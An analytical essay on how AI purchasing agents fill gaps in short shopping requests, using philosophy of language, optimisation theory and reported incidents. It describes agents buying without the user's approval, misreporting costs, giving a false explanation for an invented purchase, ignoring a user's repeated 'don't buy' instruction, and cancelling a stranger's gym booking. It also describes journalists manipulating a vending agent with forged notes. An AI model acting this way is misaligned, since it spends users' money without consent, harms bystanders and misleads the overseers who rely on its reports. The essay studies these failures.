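# Ambiguous Shopping Instructions to AI Purchasing Agents

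## What a short shopping request leaves unsaid

People have begun to shop by typing a sentence or two to an AI agent and leaving the rest to it, but a request that short usually fits many different purchases. Suppose someone types "get me a duck for the bath". This person almost certainly wants one rubber duck, yet an agent could order 500 live ducks without contradicting the request, because live ducks are ducks, an order of 500 includes one, and a duck can sit in a bath. The mistake is obvious, but the reasons it is a mistake are harder to identify. The example is invented, though a real agent has bought a live animal. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes a journalist's account of how a version of Anthropic's model Claude, running a newsroom vending machine, ordered a live fish for it.

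The shopper is the person who gives the instruction and whose money the agent spends. The 500 ducks come from a literal reading, which fits the shopper's words but not what a reasonable person would take them to mean. "Reasonable person" is a loose standard, and nobody has a tighter one. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, published on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, proposes scoring how far AI systems stray from what their users meant. It relies on the same standard and acknowledges that applying it takes human judgment.

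### The parts of a purchasing agent

A purchasing agent is an AI model, with software that gives it tools and a means of payment, that can buy things for someone. A chatbot could tell the shopper which rubber ducks have good reviews but would not buy one. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of email, where a chatbot helps with the wording but an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

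A purchasing agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a vast store of writing. The model itself only produces words. Ordinary code called the harness determines when and how to use the model and, as Schneier on Security describes it, controls the model's access to tools such as a browser or a financial service. When OpenAI unveiled its Dots agents in late September 2026, each had its own cloud computer and ran on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Muse, which Meta had launched in the United States three weeks earlier, runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, where it can open a browser and fill out forms.

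The means of payment is the newest part. In November 2026 OpenAI added a wallet for its agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card.

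The shopper's request for a duck goes to the model, which composes a search. The harness runs the search in the browser and returns the results. The model then picks a listing, and the harness fills in the order form and submits it for payment. Every field on the form is filled in, although the shopper's request didn't specify a price, seller or date.

All this is recent. At a conference panel in June 2026, the technology consultant Matt Maher said that a customer still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). By early December, Muse had reached Britain, and OpenAI had opened Dots, including its shopping features, to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan (Prayoga, 2026, *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus*). Some sellers, including Amazon, still stop agents from buying.

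Meta and OpenAI both still involve a person at payment. Meta wants a separate approval for each purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check on every one. But Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. When shoppers check their orders less often, what they receive depends more on how the agent interpreted the request.

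### The blanks on the order form

Suppose that the agent's search for a duck turns up three listings, as invented as the request itself.

| Listing | Price | Ducks in the listing | Price per duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bath duck | $6 | 1 | $6.00 |
| Ten live ducklings | $45 | 10 | $4.50 |
| 500 live ducklings | $2,000 | 500 | $4.00 |

To order anything from this catalogue, the agent has to settle at least seven matters. It has to decide whether "duck" means the toy or the bird, and how many to buy. It also has to check the unit, which is easy to overlook. The quantity on an order form is the number of each listing the buyer wants, so an agent that enters "1" beside the largest listing orders 500 ducklings. The agent accepts a total price between $6 and $2,000, although the shopper gave no budget. It picks a seller and accepts a delivery date, which may be too late if the duck is for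 a grandchild's visit on Saturday. It also accepts the seller's return terms, which probably allow a refund for a rubber duck but probably not for a crate of live birds.

The details missing from the request depend on each other. No seller in the catalogue offers live ducklings singly, so an agent that wrongly takes the request to mean a live duckling will also get the quantity wrong. At a minimum, it will order ten birds, spend $39 too much, and arrange a delivery that someone has to be home to receive.

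A short shopping request leaves out details for different reasons, and the information that would fill in one doesn't help with another, so calling the whole request "ambiguous" is too general.

A request is ambiguous when its words have two or more distinct meanings. "Duck" can mean a toy or a bird, and the shopper has one of these in mind. One can list the possible meanings, and the shopper can pick one with a single word, such as "toy".

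A vague word, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. If the shopper had asked for a small duck, a duck five centimetres long would do and one half a metre long would not, but the shopper would hesitate over some sizes in between. It helps to show the shopper a particular duck and ask whether it is small enough. Asking which meaning of "small" the shopper intended would not help, because there is only one.

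An underspecified request leaves open something the shopper cares about, such as quantity, price or size. The request "get me a duck for the bath" has no words about price, so an agent cannot work out what the shopper wants to spend by interpreting the wording more carefully. The request also leaves open which warehouse the duck ships from, but that gap does not make it underspecified, because the shopper does not care about the warehouse. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on the shopper as well as the wording, and an agent that has only the wording cannot always tell which gaps are important.

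An agent that checked requests only for ambiguous words would notice that "duck" is ambiguous and correctly choose the toy, but it could still buy 500 of them. At $6 each, they would cost $3,000, more than the live ducks cost.

### Why adding words does not finish the job

Adding detail to a request helps, but it doesn't remove all the ambiguity. "Get me one rubber duck for the bath, under $10" is worth typing because it rules out both lots of ducklings. It still allows a duck the size of a thumbnail, a second-hand duck, a duck that takes seven weeks to ship from abroad, or a $6 duck with $30 of postage. The shopper can exclude each of these with another phrase, but then somebody has to interpret that phrase. For example, "under $10 including postage" leaves it unclear whether a $6 duck complies if the purchase also enrols the shopper in a monthly subscription.

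People leave things unsaid in requests to each other too. In *Literal meaning*, the American philosopher John Searle (1978) imagined a customer who orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard and not too much relish. The kitchen then produces a hamburger a mile wide, or one inside a block of solid plastic. Even this detailed order didn't specify a size, but nobody would agree that the kitchen had filled it. Searle gave a similar example in 1992, in which a customer orders a steak with fried potatoes. The customer takes for granted, without saying so, that the staff will not deliver the meal to his house, stuff it into his pockets or set it in concrete.

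Searle thought that such a customer's order is fully literal. But he argued that literal words determine what counts as obeying an order only given certain unstated assumptions, which he called the Background. This is true even when no word is ambiguous. In another of his examples, "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet a person who stabs the lawn with a knife, or runs a mower over the cake, has disobeyed.

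*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002), which discusses the steak and cake examples, finds three properties of background assumptions in Searle's work. First, every utterance has an indefinite number of them. Second, what counts as obeying a request changes in situations strange enough for the assumptions to fail. Where people buy lawns by the strip, for example, an order to cut grass might call for slicing it with a blade. Third, a speaker cannot put the assumptions into words without relying on further assumptions, which a listener needs in order to understand the added words. Because of this third property, even a patient shopper could not solve the problem by writing a very long request, since each new item would bring its own unstated conditions.

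Not everyone accepts this. The young Searle himself defended a Principle of Expressibility, which holds that people can say whatever they can mean. The philosopher Jerrold Katz similarly held that a fuller sentence could always spell out what a speaker conveys in context, and that people use the short one because context lets them be brief. Recanati argues that the principle, at face value, conflicts with the discovery about background assumptions, though Searle denied any conflict. This dispute matters little for the purchase of a duck. Even if Katz is right and the complete request exists, nobody would type it, since by his own account people speak briefly because the full sentence would be wastefully long.

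A better objection is that millions of people specify purchases well enough every day by clicking on a picture and entering "1". They can do this because they have already seen the picture, the size, the price and the delivery date, and have done the interpreting themselves. Someone writing to an agent has no listing to point at yet, and may not yet know what they want. Extra words are still useful under Searle's argument. Adding "under $10", for example, eliminates two listings out of three. The argument does rule out a request so complete that the agent needs no judgment of its own to carry it out.

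*Understanding Computers and Cognition*, a 1986 book by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, makes the point more briefly in an exchange quoted by Schneier on Security. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person can't see any and asks where it is, and the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

The answer is true, and "water" is not ambiguous here, since the water in an eggplant is the same substance as the water in a bottle. But the answer is useless because the questioner presumably wanted a drink and didn't say so. The same answer might have helped someone who was trying to keep the refrigerator dry. The purpose determines which water is relevant, so it is fortunate that the shopper told the agent what the duck was for.

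In a reply to Winograd and Flores, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, singled out the refrigerator question for praise (McCarthy, 1986). He defended the formal, logical approach to AI that they attacked, but granted that some of their examples were a problem for the formal systems of the time. He thought the remedy was a more elaborate kind of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was sound until then, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts. Both sides therefore agreed that existing formal systems did not capture what the thirsty questioner leaves out, but they disagreed about whether logic eventually could.

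Nobody has to write these background assumptions down for language models, which learn many of them from their training text. Schneier on Security nonetheless predicts that agents will make this kind of mistake, and gives the example of an agent that buys a coffee plantation when its user wants coffee. That example and the 500 ducks are both invented, so neither is evidence of how often agents fail. A current model would very probably buy the rubber duck, because rubber ducks and baths often appear together in its training text. There is more reason to worry about unstated details for which the usual answer is less well known, or for which the particular shopper is unusual.

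### How a person arrives at one rubber duck

Pragmatics is the study of how people use the situation, earlier conversation and shared habits to work out what a speaker means. Its best-known account comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures in 1967 and published it in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*. Grice started from the idea that conversation is cooperative, and he listed four groups of maxims that cooperative speakers follow. They give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Listeners assume that the speaker is more or less following these maxims, and they work out what the speaker must have meant for this to be so.

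Grice meant his maxims to cover every kind of cooperation, including conversation. He illustrated the maxim of quantity with a car repair in which a mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. By that standard, an agent that supplies 500 ducks has violated the maxim through its action, regardless of how well it interpreted the wording of the request.

Applied to the shopper's sentence, the reasoning runs roughly like this.

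1. The shopper added "for the bath". Cooperative speakers do not add idle phrases, so the phrase should help the listener to choose among ducks.
2. If the shopper means a toy, it does help, since people commonly put toy ducks in baths. If the shopper means a bird, it is a puzzle. Few people buy birds for the bath, and somebody with such an unusual plan would expect to have to explain it.
3. So the shopper means a toy.
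4. Taken strictly, whoever buys 500 ducks has also bought "a duck". But a shopper who wanted 500 would realise that no listener could guess the number, and would have stated it. This shopper stated no number.
5. So the shopper wants one.
6. The shopper did not mention price, seller, delivery or returns. Someone with special wishes about these would probably have mentioned them, so ordinary values will do, and an ordinary rubber duck costs a few dollars.

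The result is one rubber bath duck at $6. Grammar contributes little to it. The agent gets from "for the bath" to the toy by knowing what people do with ducks, and it infers a single duck from what the shopper did not say.

A shopper's silence about a detail is good evidence only if the shopper would have spoken up when wanting something different. The inference to one duck is strong because anyone who wanted 500 would say so. The inference about delivery is much weaker, because a shopper can easily forget to mention that the grandchild comes on Saturday. The inference about colour is weaker still, because a shopper who wants a yellow duck may never have pictured any other kind. A person who reasons in Grice's way therefore ends up nearly certain about the sense and the quantity, but has little more than sensible guesses about the rest.

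New information can also overturn any of these conclusions, as in McCarthy's non-monotonic reasoning. If the shopper has spent the week asking about heat lamps and duckling feed, the ten live birds at $45 become a plausible choice, since people who raise ducklings do let them swim in the bathtub. If the shopper manages a hotel with 500 bathrooms and writes "get ducks for the baths", 500 rubber ducks may be the right order, and buying only one would be a mistake. An agent that simply refused large quantities would fail the hotel manager.

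Grice's account also assumes that speakers know roughly what their listener can work out. This is mostly true between friends. Schneier on Security observes that misunderstanding becomes more likely as two people differ more in age, culture and background. A shopper typing to an agent may have little idea whether it remembers last month's orders or knows who will be in the bath, and so can leave out something vital in good faith.

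### Blue pants

How an agent interprets the duck request depends mostly on one phrase. Other requests contain no such phrase. *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026), by three Mastercard executives, gives the hypothetical example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy "the best pair of blue pants in my size for under $50 delivered". The agent might return with teal trousers, or it might read "pants" in the British sense and return with cerulean underwear. Mastercard sells a payment system for agents, but the example is still well chosen, because the two mistakes have different causes and the shopper's careful wording prevents neither.

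Grice's method can't resolve the ambiguity in "pants", which means trousers to an American and underwear to a Briton. Both come in pairs, in sizes and in blue, and the price limit doesn't rule out underwear, which costs less than trousers. The maxim of manner, which says that a cooperative speaker avoids ambiguity, doesn't help because speakers can only avoid an ambiguity they have noticed, and neither an American nor a Briton is likely to notice this one.

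The agent has to work out the intended meaning from information outside the sentence, such as the delivery address, past orders, or the spelling in earlier messages. The dollar sign suggests American usage, but a British visitor to New York also pays in dollars. An agent with access to the shopper's past orders could probably interpret the word correctly most of the time. An agent new to the shopper would have to guess, and would tend to choose the meaning used in whichever variety of English was more common in its training text.

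None of this information helps the agent interpret "blue". An agent may establish that the shopper is an American who wants trousers and still be unable to tell whether teal is acceptable. Teal lies between blue and green, English has no fixed boundary between the two, and the shopper may have no opinion until they see a picture of the trousers. "Best" is also underspecified, since the shopper has not said whether it means the pair that lasts longest, fits most closely or has the best reviews.

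Reiskind and colleagues call these mistakes understandable and say the shopper would probably never make them in person. The mistakes are also cheap. The $50 limit doesn't help the agent tell trousers from underwear or blue from teal, but it keeps the price of a wrong guess below $50, though the person who asked for a duck had set no limit.

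## Kinds of wrong purchase, with recorded cases

Most recorded mistakes differ from the invented examples, in which an agent misreads a word such as "duck" or "pants". Real agents have bought things when the shopper wanted only a price, and have added items that were on no list. Neither mistake came from misreading a noun. Mistakes with different causes often need different remedies. Asking a shopper what "pants" means would not help an agent that has lost the record of its own orders.

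Misreading a word with several meanings is the easiest mistake to imagine, but it plays little part in the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026. Agents may still make this mistake without newspapers hearing of it, because a shopper who receives the wrong kind of pants will probably return them. The closest thing to a real case involves the verb "find".

### A search that ended in a purchase

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, where his credit cards were saved. It first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart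 instead, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, because its safeguards required it to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company was looking into why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask, which suggests there were other cases. It also promised to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

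The request was slightly ambiguous, since someone who says "find me a taxi" wants the taxi. But Operator's mistake is better explained by how online shops work than by a literal reading, because Fowler's words asked only for a search, and an agent that kept strictly to them would have stopped at a price. An agent often has to fill a cart and go to the checkout to learn what eggs cost with delivery, so a search for the cheapest delivered eggs can end one click away from buying them. Only the approval step, in which the shopper accepts or refuses a particular purchase, stood between the search and the charge, and Operator skipped it. This is overreach, which means buying something, or going further towards buying it, when the shopper would have wanted to be asked first.

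InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) describes a case from the autumn of 2026 in which the sequence of events closely matches Fowler's. A woman wanted her agent to look for a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one, paid for it out of her refund and bypassed the usual confirmation. The account is brief and second-hand, and it gives no price.

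### Items nobody requested

Machines were attempting unrequested purchases well before language models could shop. In January 2017, a San Diego morning show covered a six-year-old in Texas who had used her parents' Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, to order a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies. The anchor, Jim Patton, said he loved the girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reports that viewers then told the station their own Echos had taken the remark as a command.

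The incident may have cost nothing. The station said that devices had placed orders, but only "a handful" of people reported attempts, and Patton doubted that any purchase went through. Hackett blames Amazon's decision to turn on voice purchasing by default in devices that could not tell one person's voice from another's. Patton's sentence was clear to a person, but the devices did not detect that he was quoting somebody or that he was on television.

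An order for 72 eggs in November 2026 is harder to explain. Matt Smith, an investor, gave his agent a photo of a shopping list and received four cartons of 18 eggs. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, recounts the messages Smith posted but doesn't give the price of the eggs. The agent first replied that it could find no note explaining why it chose four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. When Smith answered that his list had no line for eggs, the agent finally said it had added them "without any reason".

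Smith called it a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why the mistake happened. The agent's own messages are weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked about an earlier action will give a plausible reason even if it has no record of the real one, and the first reason it gave here was false. Clearer wording would not have helped Smith, because his list didn't mention eggs. An approval step may not have helped either. The agent wrote that the eggs were in "the cart you checked out", and if this is true, Smith paid for them himself without noticing.

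In a December 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a Claude agent bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. Claude had interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they might sell and buy. Claude agents then traded the goods for them, with a budget of $100 each, and never went back to anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals were carried out. The duplicate purchase was discovered when the participants met to exchange their goods.

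Anthropic does not give the snowboard's price. It presents the purchase as a sign of how accurately Claude had modelled the man's tastes, but grants that a person would probably not have bought the same board twice. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* quotes a post in which the company adds that the agent had only an offhand mention of an interest in skiing to go on. The agent guessed his taste well, but taste is a poor guide to what someone still needs. People tend to own the things that suit them best already, and few want a second snowboard. An agent that knows a shopper's interests but not their possessions will therefore sometimes buy something they already have. Asking the man whether he already owned a snowboard would have prevented this purchase.

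Another purchase in the same experiment looks stranger but was not a mistake, because it followed the employee's instructions. She had told her agent it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

### Too many candles

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the founders' brief instructions were to create a store, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit.

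The shop became known for its candles. According to a Bloomberg report, Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Luna ordered too many types of scented candle, although its creators thought it fairly decent at managing stock. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times reporter who visited found candles in every shape, size and smell and wrote that Luna could not stop ordering them. Neither report describes a single enormous order or gives the cost of the candles. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months, but rent alone, at $7,500 a month, could account for $30,000 of that.

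The founders mainly blame Luna's memory. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and later listed them as merchandise. The order may have been sensible, but Luna evidently no longer had a record of what the covers were for. The Hustle adds that Luna often reordered products that did not sell.

Andon Labs had similar trouble with Mona, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson attributes the ordering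 problems to a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When earlier orders fall outside the window, the agent can no longer see them and may repeat them.

Petersson's explanation fits the repeated orders well, but not the eggs or the tomatoes. Those were wrong the first time the agent bought them, because it failed to connect its purchases with what the kitchen could do. Vague instructions don't explain much here either. A human manager told only to turn a profit would also have to decide how many candles to stock, but would see the shelves filling up.

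### The right goal by an unacceptable route

An agent can also understand what someone wants and harm somebody else to get it. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) relays a story from Australia about a man named Andrew who used an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw to book gym classes. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the gym's software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

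This was a booking rather than a purchase, and a stranger lost a place in the queue because of it. As with Fowler's eggs, Andrew had asked whether something was possible and the agent did it. The story deserves some caution, because readers of Schneier's blog pointed out inconsistencies in it, and one objected that it came from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI. A later retelling also slightly exaggerates it. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) says that the agent booked someone into a full class, but in the message Schneier first quoted, Andrew moved up one place on a waiting list.

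### The Genie coefficient

A month before the gym story, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier proposed the "Genie coefficient", a score for how far an AI system strays from what its user meant. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The score has no formula yet, but their essay on Schneier on Security describes the kinds of failure it should count and how a test might score them.

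One kind is the literal misreading, named after Dionysus, the god who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold. The agent that buys a coffee plantation is an example, as would be one that ordered 500 live ducks. In the other kind, the agent pursues the right goal by harmful means. This kind is named after the golem of Prague, a clay guardian that went to unreasonable lengths to protect its community. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an agent trying to get a concert ticket for its user, which poses as millions of buyers to improve the odds and crowds out everyone else. A single task can go wrong in both ways.

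The coefficient in Schneier on Security covers only cases in which the user is trying to work with the system and the system is trying to comply. It excludes plain error, so an agent that fetches second-quarter figures when the user asked for the third quarter's is not a genie. It also excludes manipulation by others, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants text that tricks the model into doing what its user never wanted.

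A test would put the agent in an isolated copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and shortcuts it could take. Scorers would judge it by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm. They would also have to penalise stalling, since a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing every task or asking the user too many questions. The same model would run in several harnesses that allow different amounts of freedom, to find out which limits prevent misbehaviour.

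The recorded purchases fit this scheme badly. The 72 eggs and the repeated orders at the café look like plain errors. An agent with an excellent Genie coefficient could still order the 72 eggs. The gym booking is a clear example of the harmful route. Operator's purchase of a dozen eggs did differ from what the user requested, but it fits neither kind, because the agent went beyond the literal request and did not get a cheap price either. None of these cases is a clean literal misreading like the duck example.

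EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) questions the proposal for different reasons. It disputes the claim that benchmarks neglect what users intend, arguing that people have been trying to measure this since ChatGPT appeared. It also describes the genie as an incomplete way to think about the problem.

### Deliberate misunderstanding

A shopper may understand an instruction and still choose to buy something else that fits its words, like some genies in folklore who twist wishes out of spite. A teenager who resents being sent out for "a duck for the bath" might know that a toy was meant, bring home a frozen duck from the supermarket, and use the wording as a defence. Psychologically, this differs from a literal reading by someone who never grasped what the speaker meant, though the result is the wrong duck in both cases.

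Extra detail helps a willing listener who lacks information, as "under $10" helps an agent choose among ducks. It helps much less with an unwilling listener, who can exploit the wording of each new condition. With the teenager, it would work better to remove the excuse in advance by making clear that both sides know what the request means.

Deliberate misreading isn't needed to explain any of the recorded purchases. An agent exploiting a loophole would probably cite the wording of the request, and none of these agents did. The agent that bought the 72 eggs had no wording to cite, and the gym agent reported what it had done without being asked. A skipped confirmation, a lost record and an invented list item explain the rest more simply. This doesn't prove that no agent has ever misread a request on purpose, since a deliberate misreading and a mistake can produce the same order. A record of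 the model identifying the intended meaning and then choosing another would be better evidence.

### Famous cases with other causes

The newsroom vending machine that ordered a live fish is probably the most famous of these cases, but it has nothing to do with ambiguity. The agent understood its users well enough, and they were looking for loopholes. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 Wall Street Journal journalists talked to the agent over Slack, a workplace chat service. They twice persuaded it to cut all prices to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once with forged notes of a board meeting. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, some wine and the fish, gave them all away, and finished more than $1,000 in the red.

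Other cases fail at different points:

- **Disobedience.** ClawdBytes (2026) summarises a Wired reporter's experience with an OpenClaw agent that kept trying to buy a single serving of guacamole after he had repeatedly told it not to. He could hardly have stated the limit more clearly.
- **Failure to buy anything.** An agent with instructions to buy 50 paperclips at the best price ran into websites' anti-bot checks. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* reports that it spent over $100 on processing and bought no paperclips.
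- **Lost memory.** In February 2026 an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52.4 million cryptocurrency tokens, worth about $442,000 at the time according to SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X*. Its owner, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes restarting it after a fault, which wiped out everything from the earlier conversation. This was a transfer, not a purchase.

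### Counting the incidents

Three of these cases involve eggs, which may only be because people buy eggs often and reporters find a surplus of them funny. Reports reach the public when the result is odd, when the shopper is a journalist or has an audience, or when a company has staged an experiment and wants to discuss it. Correct orders go unreported, so these cases can't show how often agents make mistakes, with eggs or anything else.

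The AI Incident Database doesn't show how often agents make unwanted purchases, because it groups similar incidents under the first one reported. A hundred unwanted grocery orders with the same cause could appear as a single entry. Project Deal reports a total of 186 deals, but the snowboard is an anecdote and doesn't show how many of those deals were unwanted. Controlled tests are a better guide to how often agents fail. In a Visa test described by Roberts (2026) in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, agents failed nearly half the time.

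## Why an unstated limit can produce an extreme order

An agent that filled the gaps in a request by choosing at random among the three listings in the invented catalogue would buy the 500 live ducklings one time in three, and the rubber duck just as often. An agent that ranks the listings by a score can do worse, because it may pick the worst listing every time.

Suppose the shopper asks for "the best value in ducks for the bath", and the agent takes value to mean a low price per duck. The 500 ducklings cost $4 each, the ten ducklings $4.50 each and the rubber duck $6, so the agent spends $2,000 on 500 ducklings. Its score gives no weight to quantity, total cost or whether the ducks are alive, so the bulk discount is enough to make the largest order score highest.

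A more thorough search makes the result worse. If a fourth seller offers 5,000 ducklings at $3.50 each, the agent switches to that listing and spends $17,500. An agent that chose among the four listings at random would still buy the rubber duck one time in four.

An agent pushes an omitted detail to an extreme only when doing so improves its score. Sellers charge less per duck for larger lots, so an agent looking for a low price per duck will tend to order more ducks. Colour probably doesn't affect the price, so the agent would choose one arbitrarily. An agent that scored options by total price would correctly choose the $6 rubber duck here, but in a larger catalogue it would tend to choose the smallest and flimsiest duck.

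Read literally, the original request, "get me a duck for the bath", fits all three listings equally well, so it gives the agent no way to rank them. A literal reading can explain why an agent would accept the 500 ducklings, but not why it would prefer them. That preference must come from something else, such as a habit of looking for bargains or a shopping site that sorts results by unit price.

### Russell's remark and two objections

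The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org. Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. In the duck catalogue, the objective is the price per duck, so the agent can lower it by ordering more ducks, with no limit on the quantity or total cost.

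Russell wrote that optimizers often set unconstrained variables to extreme values, and critics have questioned how often this happens. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a system will probably choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which real systems do not. This objection is weaker for shopping than for most tasks, because a listing gives the exact price and quantity, and those are the variables that go wrong. It is stronger when the agent is unsure of something that affects its score. For example, an agent scored only on price still has a reason to buy elsewhere if it doubts that a seller will deliver 5,000 cheap ducklings.

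*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asks what happens when the objective is an ordinary value instead of a maximum. An AI that wants to make as many widgets as possible gains by taking over the world's widget industry, but an AI that wants to make 15 could apparently just run the factory well. The essay then argues that even this goal may be unsafe. If v is the number of widgets, a natural score is −(v − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. The average score then works out as

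−(average of v − 15)² − variance of v.

A factory that always makes 15 widgets scores 0. One that makes 10 or 20 with equal chance also averages 15 but scores −25. The AI can therefore raise its score by making output more predictable, and it might build excess capacity or seize control of its suppliers to do this. A shopper who insists that a duck arrive by Saturday could face a small version of this problem. The agent might order one duck from each of ten sellers, because each extra order slightly raises the chance that at least one will arrive on time.

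### What the theorem proves

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a stated goal that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps improving its score on those J attributes as far as the resources allow.

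Their first theorem is that if a robot's changes to the world settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the stated goal is at its minimum in that state. If one missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and improve its score, so the state would not be final.

Reaching the floor may do little harm if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem shows that it does serious harm under two conditions. One is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The other is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. Under these conditions, a robot that fully optimises an incomplete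 goal will eventually bring the human's utility to or below any given level, however low, regardless of which attributes the human mentioned or what method the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They gave it a goal that included only the first two. Total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes.

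Applying the model to ducks means describing the purchase in terms of things the shopper always wants more of, such as savings per duck, money left in the account, and space free of ducks. The order for 500 ducklings increases the savings per duck but reduces the other two.

A shopping task meets some of the conditions. The stated goal is always incomplete, and bulk discounts create the required trade-off between a low unit price and the money left over. It's also plausible that pursuing a lower unit price eventually becomes undesirable, since saving another ten cents per duck matters less as the account empties.

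Other conditions of the theorem fit purchasing agents badly. The robot in the model makes small, smooth changes without end, but a purchasing agent usually chooses once from a finite list and stops. If the largest lot in the catalogue had been ten ducklings, the agent would have spent $45. The possible loss is also too limited for the theorem's conclusion of unlimited harm to apply, because an agent can only spend what the account or card allows. A spending cap limits the loss further. The theorem therefore explains well why a bad duck order tends to be too large, but it cannot predict how large the order will be or how often agents will place one.

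Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model would help. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the stated goal is a gain overall. They concede that this is hard to build. A purchasing agent could not follow the rule strictly, because paying for an order changes the shopper's bank balance.

The other change is to let the human revise the goal at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the human names the attributes that currently matter most, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Combining both changes leads to the best possible outcome in the model. In a shop, however, the agent can spend the whole $2,000 in a single click, so the shopper would have to revise the goal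 before it pays.

### Treating the request as evidence

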